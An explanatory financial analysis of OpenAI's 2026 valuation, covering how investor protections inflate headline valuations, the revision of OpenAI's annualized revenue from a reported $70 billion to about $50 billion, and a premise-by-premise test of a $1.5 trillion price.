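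Gornall and Strebulaev measured how much these rights inflate the valuations of 135 American unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They read the legal documents that set out the rights of each company's shares, and found that the average company had eight classes of share. They then built a model in which a company's value moves up and down at random until, at some unknown date, the company goes public, finds a buyer or closes down. The model calculates what each class of share would receive in each outcome. Finally, they assumed that the newest investors paid a fair price for their own shares, and calculated the value of the whole company implied by that price.

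The published version of *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) found that the reported valuations of 135 companies were on average 48% above fair value. Fourteen companies' valuations were more than twice their fair value, and 65 companies were worth less than $1 billion. The gap was larger for common shares, with the newest share price 56% above what a common share was worth. About 30% of the companies had promised their latest investors repayment ahead of everyone else, 24% had given them a veto over low-priced IPOs and 15% had guaranteed them a return in an IPO.

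The 2017 working paper shows how much each term matters, using an imaginary company much like the one above. The post-money valuation is $1 billion in every row.

| Change to the standard deal | How far the valuation exceeds fair value |
|---|---|
| None ($100 million raised, money back in a sale, 5% of shares set aside for future options) | 30% |
| No shares set aside for future options | 23% |
| New investors repaid before earlier ones | 36% |
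| New investors get twice their money back in a sale | 94% |
| Money back guaranteed in an IPO | 56% |
| A 25% return guaranteed in an IPO | 75% |
| Only $10 million raised | 44% |
| $400 million raised | 14% |

Even a deal with standard terms overstates the company's value by 30%. In the last two rows, the overstatement depends on how much investors put in. When they invest $400 million, their own shares, which are worth what they paid, make up a large part of the valuation. When they invest $10 million, almost all of the valuation comes from other people's less protected shares, so the overstatement is larger.

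Square is an example of this effect. It promised its October 2014 investors at least $18.56 per share in an IPO, 20% more than they paid, and put them ahead of all other shareholders. The model valued Square at $2.2 billion, compared with the headline valuation of $6 billion. Thirteen months later, Square went public at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before the money it raised. The protected investors received $93 million worth of extra shares. One case can't validate the model, but the stock market's price was much closer to the model's estimate than to the headline valuation.

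### Does this apply to OpenAI?

Dividing $1.25 trillion by 1.48 gives about $845 billion, but this is not a reliable estimate of OpenAI's real value. The 48% is an average over companies with very different terms, and OpenAI's terms are mostly unknown. In the working paper, the overstatement ranged from 5% to 250%.

Reporters have established the autumn round's price, the size of the first payment, the names of several investors and a plan to raise up to $20 billion in two parts. OpenAI declined to comment when the first part closed. None of the reports specifies which class of share investors bought, whether they would get their money back first in a sale, or whether they have any protection against a low IPO price. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the kind of document Gornall and Strebulaev relied on, would show most of this.

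More is known about the March round, in which Bloomberg reported that $35 billion of Amazon's investment was conditional. Amazon could see how OpenAI did before paying that part, which an ordinary shareholder cannot do. Because that choice has value, Amazon may have been willing to accept a slightly higher share price than it would have for shares alone, although nobody outside the deal can say how much higher.

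OpenAI is also much larger than any company in the study. In 2017 the study put the combined reported valuation of the world's unicorns, more than 200 companies, at over $700 billion. OpenAI alone was worth more than that on paper by March 2026. Large companies tend to have steadier values than small ones, and protection against a fall is worth less if a fall is less likely. But steadiness had only a small effect on the study's result. The study assumed that a company's value swings by about 90% a year, and changing that to anything between 50% and 130% kept the result for the standard deal between 26% and 31%.

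The nearness of an IPO is more important. Preferred shares normally convert into common shares in a large enough IPO and lose the right to be repaid first. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, and very few companies could afford to buy it before then. An ordinary liquidation preference is therefore probably worth less at OpenAI than at a typical company in the study. For the same reason, an IPO ratchet or a veto would be worth more. Investors in a bridge round have good reason to ask for one, since they are buying shortly before the IPO tests the price.

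The small size of the first close suggests a larger overstatement. Investors bought just under 0.9% of OpenAI, close to the share sold in the table's example of a company raising $10 million at a $1 billion valuation. But the study found that the effect shrinks when a company already has many preferred shares with an equal claim to repayment. If the March investors hold such shares, the new investors would rank equally for repayment with up to $122 billion of earlier investment.

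The model also assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price, and it can't correct for the error if they didn't. The assumption is reasonable for a venture capital fund whose only interest is the shares, but weaker for SoftBank and the Emirati investors, who may have had other reasons to accept a high price. If they paid too much, the headline valuation would be too high even if every share had identical rights.

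$1.25 trillion probably overstates what OpenAI's shares were worth in total, since private investors usually get at least a liquidation preference. The study is of little use for estimating by how much. If the new shares carry the same rights as all the others, most of this objection no longer applies.

### Sales by employees and earlier investors

In a secondary sale, employees or investors sell shares they already own, and the company receives none of the money. In November, investors wired the money to OpenAI itself, so that payment was not a secondary sale. Neither the Reuters report nor 凤凰网's account of Bloomberg's report mentions employees selling shares alongside it or gives a secondary price to compare with the $1.25 trillion.

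Secondary prices are an imperfect check on the headline valuation, even though the sellers know the company, because they are often for common shares, while the headline valuation is based on the price of preferred shares. Gornall and Strebulaev describe an offer on EquityZen, a site where investors can buy shares in private companies. The offer was for common shares in the shopping company Wish at $49, a 20.6% discount to what recent investors had paid. It did not make clear that those investors had bought preferred shares, which were less risky. If another company had bought Wish for $750 million, the preferred shareholders would have got all their money back and the EquityZen buyers would have got nothing.

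In the study, a common share was worth on average about 36% less than the newest preferred share. If OpenAI were typical, and its preferred shares were priced at a $1.25 trillion valuation, a fair price for its common shares would imply a headline valuation of about $800 billion. A secondary sale at that price would make dramatic news, but it would be consistent with the preferred price. A sale of common shares at or above the price of the round would be more surprising.

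The same caution applies to members of the public who may soon be offered shares. According to 凤凰网, Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI was working with investment banks to sell shares to wealthy individuals and small investors. Before buying, these investors would need to know whether their shares have the same rights as those the large investors bought.

### Why $1.25 trillion was not a down round

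A down round is a sale of new shares at a lower price per share than in the previous round. Earlier investors learn that they overpaid, and employees' shares lose value.

The autumn sale would have been a down round only if the pre-money valuation had been below $852 billion. In the previous round, in March, each of the 852 imaginary shares cost $1 billion, and in November each cost $1.47 billion. The $1.5 trillion and $1.4 trillion valuations that OpenAI had wanted don't affect this comparison, because nobody had bought shares at those valuations.

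This assumes that OpenAI had issued no other shares since March. It had probably issued some, for instance to staff, and at any given valuation, more shares mean a lower price per share. A company's valuation can therefore rise in a down round. With 10% more shares, for example, a pre-money valuation of $900 billion would have meant a share price about 4% lower than in March. At $1.25 trillion, however, the price would have fallen only if OpenAI had increased its share count by 47% in about seven months. Nothing suggests that it issued nearly that many shares.

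A company's share price can rise without the company becoming more valuable. In August 2008, during the financial crisis and after several failed launches, the rocket company SpaceX raised money at a valuation 36% higher than before by promising the new investors twice their money back. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate, using their model, that the company's fair value had fallen by 67%. Something similar could have happened at OpenAI only if the November investors got far better terms than the March investors. Nobody has reported such terms, and the simpler explanation is that investors thought OpenAI was worth more in November than in March, though not as much as OpenAI thought.

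## How $70 billion of annualized revenue became $50 billion

On September 29, 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation, and Axios reported that the company's annualized revenue was almost $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times reported that the figure was almost $50 billion. A $1.4 trillion valuation would be about 20 times the first revenue figure and about 28 times the second.

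The two figures differed because they counted different things, not because OpenAI's sales had collapsed in those nine days. The higher figure probably also contained an arithmetic mistake.

### What annualized revenue measures

Annualized revenue, also called the run rate, is a company's revenue over a recent short period, scaled up to a year. A company that earned $1 billion last month has annualized revenue of $12 billion, regardless of what it earned in the previous eleven months. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), the Axios report behind the $70 billion figure, uses "annual recurring revenue" for the same thing, though that term properly covers only revenue from subscriptions and contracts that renew.

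When a company is growing fast, its annualized revenue is far higher than the revenue it has earned over a year. Mills notes that Anthropic's prospectus showed revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for 2025. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $47 billion. OpenAI's gap was smaller. When an interviewer asked Altman in late 2025 about reported annual revenue of $13 billion, he said the company was doing "well more" than that, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of the year was $21.4 billion, according to Muppidi's summary in *Sources* of reporting by The Information.

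Contracted revenue is money that customers have agreed to pay for services the company hasn't delivered yet. Oracle, for example, has long-term contracts to supply OpenAI with computing power. A forecast can also include sales to customers who haven't signed anything. OpenAI also had a $70 billion forecast for the end of 2026, which made the September figure even easier to misread.

### How the choice of period changes the figure

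OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, a Reuters report published by KSL. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters. If the 50% refers to quarterly revenue, third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, or $40 billion annualized, but OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue was almost $50 billion.

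Both figures can be right, because September was the month with the highest revenue in the quarter. The table is an illustration, since OpenAI doesn't publish monthly revenue. It assumes that "almost $50 billion" means $48 billion and that revenue grew by the same percentage each month, compounding to the 77% quarterly growth in annualized revenue that OpenAI reported to investors.

| Month (2026) | Revenue in the month | Multiplied by 12 |
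|---|---|---|
| June | $2.3 billion | $27 billion |
| July | $2.7 billion | $33 billion |
| August | $3.3 billion | $40 billion |
| September | $4.0 billion | $48 billion |

Revenue for July, August and September adds up to $10 billion, the same as the estimate from the quarterly figures. This is decent evidence for the $50 billion figure. OpenAI's own annualized revenue could not have been $68 billion or $70 billion, because at similar growth rates the company would have had to bring in more than $14 billion that quarter.

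A shorter period would have given an even higher figure. On the same assumptions, annualizing revenue from the last day of September alone gives about $53 billion. A company with growing sales can therefore add billions to its annualized revenue just by measuring over a shorter, more recent period. If sales start to fall, measuring this way gives a lower figure than a longer period would.

### How OpenAI calculates it

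OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates annualized revenue, according to Forlini. In 2024, Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati described the measure in The Information's *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. The Information's report on February 2026, when the figure passed $25 billion, described it instead as the last four weeks' revenue multiplied by 12, according to Muppidi.

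Taken literally, the four-week method understates the annual pace, because twelve four-week periods cover only 48 weeks. If OpenAI used it in September, the $50 billion figure would correspond to about $54 billion over a full year.

Landymore describes a less mechanical method, in which OpenAI starts with its income from active subscriptions over a period such as a month or a quarter, then extrapolates from recent usage to estimate a year's income. Usage matters because developers and many businesses pay based on how much they use the models, so their bills can change a lot from month to month.

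These accounts may describe the same calculation. If OpenAI assumes usage will stay at its recent level, projecting it over a year is the same as multiplying by 12. If it assumes usage will keep growing, part of its annualized revenue is a forecast. Landymore calls the projections optimistic but doesn't give the growth assumption, and without it outsiders can't tell how much of the figure is forecast.

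### Gross and net revenue

Many customers buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bills them and keeps part of the payment. The model's developer can record the whole payment as revenue (gross) or only its own share (net).

The Axios article *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains the difference with help from accounting professor Francine McKenna. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, so the table uses a $16 cut for both methods.

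| | Gross (Anthropic's method) | Net (OpenAI's method for certain sales) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Cloud provider's cut, listed as a cost | $16 | None |
| Left for the AI company | $84 | $84 |

The company ends up with the same money under either accounting method, but gross accounting makes it look larger and any given valuation look cheaper relative to revenue.

US accounting rules determine which method a company must use, based on who controls the service before it reaches the customer. A company that controls the service is the principal and records the full price, while one that only arranges for someone else to provide it is an agent and records its fee or share. To judge control, accountants look at factors such as who is responsible for making the service work and who sets the price. McKenna similarly attributed the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic to who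 controls the customer relationship and who has to deliver the product.

A developer that sells its model through a cloud provider's marketplace and remains responsible for it is probably the principal, but the provider probably is if it sells the model as part of its own service, under its own terms. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic reach different answers and both comply with the rules, which is possible because they have different contracts with their partners.

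An investor could have compared the two companies by converting Anthropic's revenue to net. Sales through cloud partners made up half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to KSL, and the partners kept about 16% of those sales, or 8% of total revenue. If the proportions were the same in July 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion would be about $60 billion net. This conversion subtracts about $5 billion, whereas converting OpenAI's figure to gross supposedly added $20 billion.

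### From $40 billion in August to $70 billion in September

On August 13, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) described this as roughly double the rate at the end of 2025. *冲刺IPO，OpenAI年化收入已达400亿美元*, 鲍's Chinese account of the Bloomberg report, says OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told staff that annualized revenue grew more than 20% in July alone. It also says that OpenAI and Anthropic might be counting revenue differently.

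The August figure included revenue that OpenAI used to receive when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to Azure cloud customers, a person with knowledge of the figure told The Information. OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April, when the two companies changed their commercial agreement, but the problem with the figure became public only in October. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) covers this point and compares the main accounts of the episode.

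Axios reported on September 29 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was almost $70 billion. Its sources said that annualized revenue had grown more than 70% since the start of the third quarter and that revenue from businesses had more than doubled. CNBC reported a total of $68 billion.

On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, citing documents the company had given investors. According to 鲍 in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, the figure in the same documents for the end of July was about $30 billion. If these figures are right, OpenAI had grown by about 40% since December rather than doubled.

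| Reported | Figure | Date it applies to | What it included |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 13 | Over $40 billion | Mid-August | Azure sales that no longer brought OpenAI money |
| September 29 | Almost $70 billion | September | Partners' sales, supposedly counted gross |
| October 8 | About $30 billion | End of July | OpenAI's own share |
| October 8 | Almost $50 billion | End of September | OpenAI's own share |
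| October 9 | $70 billion or more | End of December | A forecast |

### Did the 70% compare net with gross?

If someone had compared a net figure for June with a gross figure for September, the growth would have come out much higher than 70%. Second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion is about $27 billion a year, net. Going from there to $68 billion is growth of about 150%. Going from $27 billion to almost $50 billion is growth of roughly 80%, close to the 77% in OpenAI's October presentation, which Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, describes. (鲍 calls the 77% growth over a year earlier, but the second-quarter revenue fits Wheatley's description of it as growth during the third quarter.)

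So the 70% was most likely a fair comparison of net revenue with net revenue, and it held up much better than the $70 billion did. In October, a reader could easily have made the opposite mistake by comparing the new $50 billion with August's $40 billion and concluding that OpenAI had grown by only 25%. That comparison understated growth because the August figure included Azure sales and the new one did not.

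The $70 billion figure seems to have come from applying the right growth rate to the wrong starting figure. A person with knowledge of OpenAI's communications told The Information that the September reports stemmed from one investor's estimate, according to Dina. The investor made it after Friar, the finance chief, said annualized revenue had grown 70% from the end of June to the end of September. The reports don't include the investor's calculation, but the most recent public figure at the time was August's $40 billion, and a 70% increase would bring that to $68 billion, the figure CNBC reported.

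That calculation would have been wrong in two ways. The $40 billion included Azure sales, and because it dated from mid-August, it already reflected July's growth of more than 20%. The 70% also included July, so the investor would have counted that month's growth twice.

The explanation that the $70 billion was OpenAI's revenue counted Anthropic's way is harder to reconcile with the numbers. For $50 billion net to become $70 billion gross, OpenAI's partners would have to keep $20 billion a year. If they kept 16% of sales, as Anthropic's partners do, they would have to sell $125 billion of OpenAI's services a year, which is impossible if gross revenue is only $70 billion.

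The gap makes more sense if most of it was Microsoft's sales on Azure, from which OpenAI by then received nothing. In that case, the comparison with Anthropic was poor even if the arithmetic was correct, because Anthropic keeps about $84 of every $100 that customers spend through its cloud partners, while OpenAI would have been counting sales of which it kept none. CNBC's source also mentioned partnerships with companies like Nvidia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, which makes the gap harder to explain. No account lists the partners or gives the amount from each.

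### Were investors misled?

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion less than investors "had been led to believe", as Hürriyet Daily News put it. Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated to investors, at a separate event, that September's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) also attributes the earlier figure to the company, but its wording is so close to Reuters' that it may not be independent confirmation.

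If OpenAI did give the $70 billion figure, the timing looks bad. The company was trying to sell $30 billion of shares at a $1.4 trillion valuation to investors who had little other information, and $70 billion would have put it ahead of Anthropic's last reported figure of $65 billion.

People defending the company gave a different account. A source familiar with the documents told CNN that the $70 billion did not come from OpenAI. The Financial Times attributed it to "attempts by OpenAI's own investors to produce a direct comparison" with Anthropic. Axios' sources said that investors had wanted a figure based on Anthropic's method, and that the $70 billion was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue to match. These sources were also anonymous, and anyone close to OpenAI had a reason to blame the investors.

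Friar's statement could explain both versions. If she gave investors only a growth rate and one of them calculated a total from it, OpenAI never stated the $70 billion figure, but someone at the event could easily have thought it had. This is the most likely explanation, mainly because the arithmetic fits so well. It does not settle whether Friar said anything about the starting point, or whether anyone at OpenAI saw the investor's estimate before it reached reporters.

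OpenAI still deserves some blame because it knew its own revenue but left the $70 billion figure uncorrected for nine days during a share sale. The Information reported that OpenAI did not dispute the earlier figures. OpenAI's lawyers may have wanted silence while the regulator had its draft IPO papers. But someone at the company could have corrected the number anonymously, which is how other people had spread it.

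The harm to investors in the round was probably small. OpenAI's own documents gave them the lower figure about a month before the first close, and by then the price had fallen to $1.25 trillion. A request for comparable figures was also reasonable. The mistake was presenting the resulting figure to the public as OpenAI's annualized revenue, without mentioning partners' sales.

On October 9, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected annualized revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year and had shared this forecast with investors in the round. To reach it, revenue would have had to grow about 40% in three months, a slower rate than in the third quarter. At the end of November, annualized revenue was still about $50 billion.

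### The fall in AI stocks on October 8

OpenAI has no listed shares, so investors sold shares in companies that supply it or depend on the same demand. Wheatley reported most of the share-price falls below, and 鲍 reported those for Applied Optoelectronics and Coherent.

| Company | What it sells | Fall on October 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Optoelectronics | Optical parts for data centers | 13% |
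| Coherent | Optical parts for data centers | 9.6% |
| CoreWeave | Rented computing power for AI | 8% |
| Oracle | Cloud computing, with large OpenAI contracts | 5.5% |
| Intel | Chips | 5.3% |
| Super Micro Computer | Servers | Almost 5% |
| AMD and Broadcom | Chips | 4% each |
| Nvidia | Chips | 2.9% |

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 1.25% in its worst day since mid-August, and the broader S&P 500 fell 0.5%. Both had opened lower before the Financial Times published its report and fell faster afterward, so the report explains only part of the day's losses.

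The lower figure was more useful to a supplier such as Oracle, because OpenAI has to pay for computing power out of the money it receives. Customers' total spending on OpenAI's models, including what they pay Microsoft, is a better guide to overall demand for AI. If the two figures differed only because of accounting, that demand was unchanged. But if the investor counted July's growth twice, the $70 billion also overstated demand, and shareholders who had relied on it had some reason to sell.

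US technology futures, which let investors bet on share prices before the stock market opens, rebounded the next day, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026).

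## The argument for $1.5 trillion, premise by premise

OpenAI has never published a full argument for a $1.5 trillion valuation. The strongest case its supporters could make has five premises:

1. OpenAI's revenue is large and growing fast.
2. The growth will last.
3. Anthropic's valuation shows what investors pay for such revenue.
4. OpenAI's losses will turn into profits.
5. Investors came to OpenAI, so demand supports the price.

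Some of these looked stronger in mid-September, when OpenAI named the price, than they did in early December.

### Premise 1: revenue is large and growing fast

OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second (Wheatley, *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, 2026). It reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Most figures about OpenAI come from unnamed sources, but Friar, the finance chief, gave the $10 billion figure in an interview (21世纪经济报道, *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍*, 2026).

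Much of the growth came from businesses. OpenAI said its annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. In August, Friar told investors that the company was already making more from businesses than from consumers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026). If businesses supplied half of June's annualized revenue of roughly $27 billion, the doubling accounts for about 60% of the summer's growth.

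Growth then nearly stopped. On December 3, The Wall Street Journal reported that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. That was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the fourth quarter. Consumers and businesses both spent less than the company expected, according to *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026).

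The shortfall fits the forecast OpenAI shared with investors in October, of at least $70 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year. Steady growth from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months would have passed $63 billion at the end of November, and $50 billion is about 20% less than that. So the target OpenAI missed was probably the one it had shown to prospective investors. To reach $70 billion on time, its annualized revenue would have to grow 40% in December.

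OpenAI's defenders can reasonably reply that, although the company has lost the extra growth the summer surge seemed to promise, it is about where it expected to be before the surge. September was the strongest month of the third quarter, so even if annualized revenue stays at $50 billion, fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third. That would bring revenue for 2026 to $35 billion, which matches the company's latest forecast, reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), and is just below the $36 billion it forecast in July.

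The first premise was therefore true in September. In December, OpenAI's revenue was still large, at more than double its level at the end of 2025, but it was no longer growing fast.

### Premise 2: the growth will last

In a July presentation seen by the Financial Times, OpenAI forecast that its revenue would rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. That is average growth of about 77% a year. A newer forecast, which covers only 2027, has revenue tripling to about $105 billion that year. Dina notes that OpenAI gave investors the same figure.

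If OpenAI starts 2027 with annualized revenue of $50 billion, its revenue would need to grow by about 11% every month to meet the forecast of $105 billion for the year. Its annualized revenue would then reach about $175 billion by December. OpenAI grew faster than that last summer, but hardly grew at all in October and November.

The Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Several early testers said publicly that they disliked it. Forlini reported in December that one tester "genuinely hated" certain aspects of it and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but was impressed by GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer. A few testers' opinions don't prove much by themselves, but they are consistent with the sales figures.

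If a disappointing model caused the stall, a better one could end it. *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026) reports that new models had lifted annualized revenue by about 20% in July. This is a good reason to expect growth to return at some point, but a weaker one to expect it to last until 2030, because customers who come for one model can leave when a rival releases a better one. Google's Neon model, out since late November, has been gaining share on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

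OpenAI cut its prices sharply to win business customers from Anthropic and from cheap models whose weights anyone can download. Customers may therefore have used its models more in the autumn even though revenue was flat. Nobody has published the usage figures that would show whether they did. Even if usage grew, that alone would not meet the forecasts, which are for revenue.

OpenAI responded to the report by pointing to newer businesses. It told The Wall Street Journal that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity, where it sells products under its Daybreak program. It told Fortune that enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter. OpenAI doesn't dispute the $50 billion figure in the statements that Forlini and Landymore quote. The enterprise growth it cited came before the stall.

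Advertising is the easiest of these to check. Friar said ChatGPT's advertising business was running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI has signed up 100,000 advertisers, so the business is real. But $3 billion is only 6% of the company's annualized revenue, and it reflects one of the best shopping weeks of the year. At the end of November, OpenAI was about $12.5 billion short of its plan, more than four times its annualized advertising revenue. OpenAI has given no revenue figure for cybersecurity.

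In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors not to expect growth comparable to its past rates, which it attributed partly to early adoption and rapid initial expansion by customers. This warning also applies to OpenAI. Anthropic has a legal incentive to be pessimistic in such a document, but its quarterly growth had already fallen from 144% to about 47%.

On the evidence of early December, the second premise rests on hope about future models, and the most recent model made it harder to believe. The forecast for 2030 could still come true, because two bad months don't rule it out for a company that has just more than doubled its revenue in a year.

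### Premise 3: Anthropic shows what investors pay for such revenue

A revenue multiple is a valuation divided by yearly revenue. At $1.5 trillion, OpenAI's multiple was 21 based on the $70 billion of annualized revenue reported in September, but 30 based on the actual figure of $50 billion. The reported revenue made the shares look almost 30% cheaper relative to revenue than they were.

Anthropic is the obvious comparison, since it sells similar products and now has a public share price. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its IPO valuation of about $1.5 trillion was therefore 22 times annualized revenue. OpenAI's quarterly revenue of $10 billion is $40 billion a year, so its multiple is 31 at the $1.25 trillion valuation investors agreed to and 38 at the $1.5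 trillion it wanted.

OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through partners differently, which makes OpenAI look expensive. One rough adjustment multiplies OpenAI's revenue by 70/50, the ratio of the two September figures, to approximate gross accounting. Another cuts Anthropic's revenue by 8%, roughly the share of its 2025 revenue that its cloud partners kept.

| Price | Valuation | Multiple on reported revenue | With OpenAI's revenue raised 40% | With Anthropic's revenue cut 8% |
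|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, paid in November | $1.25 trillion | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| OpenAI, wanted in September | $1.5 trillion | 38 | 27 | 38 |
| Anthropic, IPO | About $1.5 trillion | 22 | 22 | 24 |
| Anthropic, December 4 | About $2.2 trillion | 32 | 32 | 35 |

The first adjustment makes OpenAI at $1.25 trillion exactly as expensive as Anthropic was at its IPO. The adjustment is a bad one because it relies on the $70 billion figure, which was probably a miscalculation.

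The second adjustment is based on money that Anthropic's partners actually kept. On that basis, OpenAI's November investors paid about 30% more per dollar of revenue than Anthropic's IPO investors, and would have paid 56% more at a $1.5 trillion valuation.

Anthropic's rally then changed the comparison. Its shares were about 45% above their IPO price on December 4, according to Forlini, which gives the $2.2 trillion in the table. The Financial Times had put Anthropic's market value at $1.4 trillion a few days earlier, probably using a price from before the rally. Against the December price, OpenAI looks about 10% cheaper than Anthropic at $1.25 trillion and only 8% more expensive at $1.5 trillion. This comparison is the best available evidence for the $1.5 trillion valuation.

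The comparison is fragile evidence, though. Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in a week. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) attributes the rise to the company's inclusion in a major share index and to news that its models might have broken some encryption standards. Funds that track an index have to buy whatever is in it. Investors can't infer from either event what a dollar of OpenAI's revenue is worth. The comparison also moved from "56% too expensive" to "8% too expensive" in under three weeks, so it can't support a precise price.

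All these multiples also treat a dollar of revenue as worth the same at both companies. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15%, so it kept 15 cents of each dollar of revenue after running costs, excluding certain expenses. OpenAI's margin was minus 109%. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another." OpenAI's $1.25 trillion was 17% below Anthropic's IPO valuation, but by December 4 it was more than 40% below Anthropic's market value.

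The multiples also leave out growth. Both companies grew by just under 50% in the third quarter. That was a slowdown for Anthropic, and its executives had to calm major investors' concerns, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. OpenAI's investors had more to worry about, because the company was flat in October and November.

The companies also have a different mix of customers. Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on language model APIs, nearly double OpenAI's share, according to figures Pejic cites from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor. OpenAI is stronger with consumers. Two investors who spoke to Forlini in October saw this as an advantage, and one thought it could lead to higher margins, though it hasn't so far.

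Pejic concludes that OpenAI is in a "down-round trap" because an IPO would probably value it far below $1.25 trillion. That slightly overstates the case. At Anthropic's December multiple, after the 8% adjustment, OpenAI would be worth about $1.4 trillion, so an IPO would value it below $1.25 trillion only if investors discounted it by more than 10% for its losses. But at Anthropic's IPO multiple, OpenAI would be worth about $960 billion even without a discount.

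### Premise 4: losses will turn into profits

Comparisons with Anthropic can't settle whether both companies are overpriced. Another way to test the price is to work backwards from what a buyer needs. Someone who pays $1.5 trillion and wants a return of 15% a year for five years needs OpenAI to end up worth

$1.5 trillion × 1.15⁵ ≈ $3 trillion

If investors then value the company at 25 times its yearly profit, that profit has to be about $120 billion.

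OpenAI earlier forecast revenue of about $280 billion in 2030, and raised this to $350 billion in the July presentation. (The presentation also included a forecast of $278 billion in total cash burn over five years, which should not be confused with the older revenue forecast.) A profit of $120 billion would be 43% of the older revenue forecast and 34% of the newer one. Microsoft, one of the most profitable large companies in the world, made a profit of about 36% of revenue in its 2025 financial year. OpenAI would therefore need to grow tenfold and reach a profit margin close to Microsoft's.

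The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Value needed after five years | Yearly profit needed | Share of $350 billion | Share of $280 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 trillion | $121 billion | 34% | 43% |
| Buyer pays $1.25 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $101 billion | 29% | 36% |
| Buyer accepts 10% a year | $2.4 trillion | $97 billion | 28% | 35% |
| Buyer wants 25% a year | $4.6 trillion | $183 billion | 52% | 65% |
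| Company worth 20 times profit | $3.0 trillion | $151 billion | 43% | 54% |
| Company worth 35 times profit | $3.0 trillion | $86 billion | 25% | 31% |
| OpenAI issues 10% more shares | $3.3 trillion | $133 billion | 38% | 47% |

OpenAI will almost certainly issue more shares, diluting the buyer's stake, since it expects to keep spending more cash than it takes in. But five years from late 2026 is late 2031, so the buyer gets a year of growth beyond the forecast. A patient investor who accepts 10% a year has a plausible path to that return, while a venture capital fund that wants 25% would need revenue to go far beyond $350 billion.

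OpenAI's adjusted operating margin improved from minus 150% in the second quarter to minus 109% in the third, according to documents that The Wall Street Journal saw, but its adjusted loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Revenue grew by $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of extra costs. If that ratio held, the margin would keep improving toward minus 24% but OpenAI would never make a profit.

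Defenders can fairly object that many of those costs are for research on future models rather than for serving today's customers. OpenAI could cut them and look much healthier. But GPT-6.2 suggests that sales suffer when a new model disappoints, and a company that spends less on research will probably have more disappointing models. Cutting research would therefore support the fourth premise but weaken the second.

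The long-term plan doesn't show large profits either, at least before 2030. OpenAI expected total revenue of $840 billion from 2026 to 2030 and spending of about $856 billion on computing alone. The computing estimate was around $600 billion in February, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI could still be very profitable in 2031, but investors would have to take that on trust.

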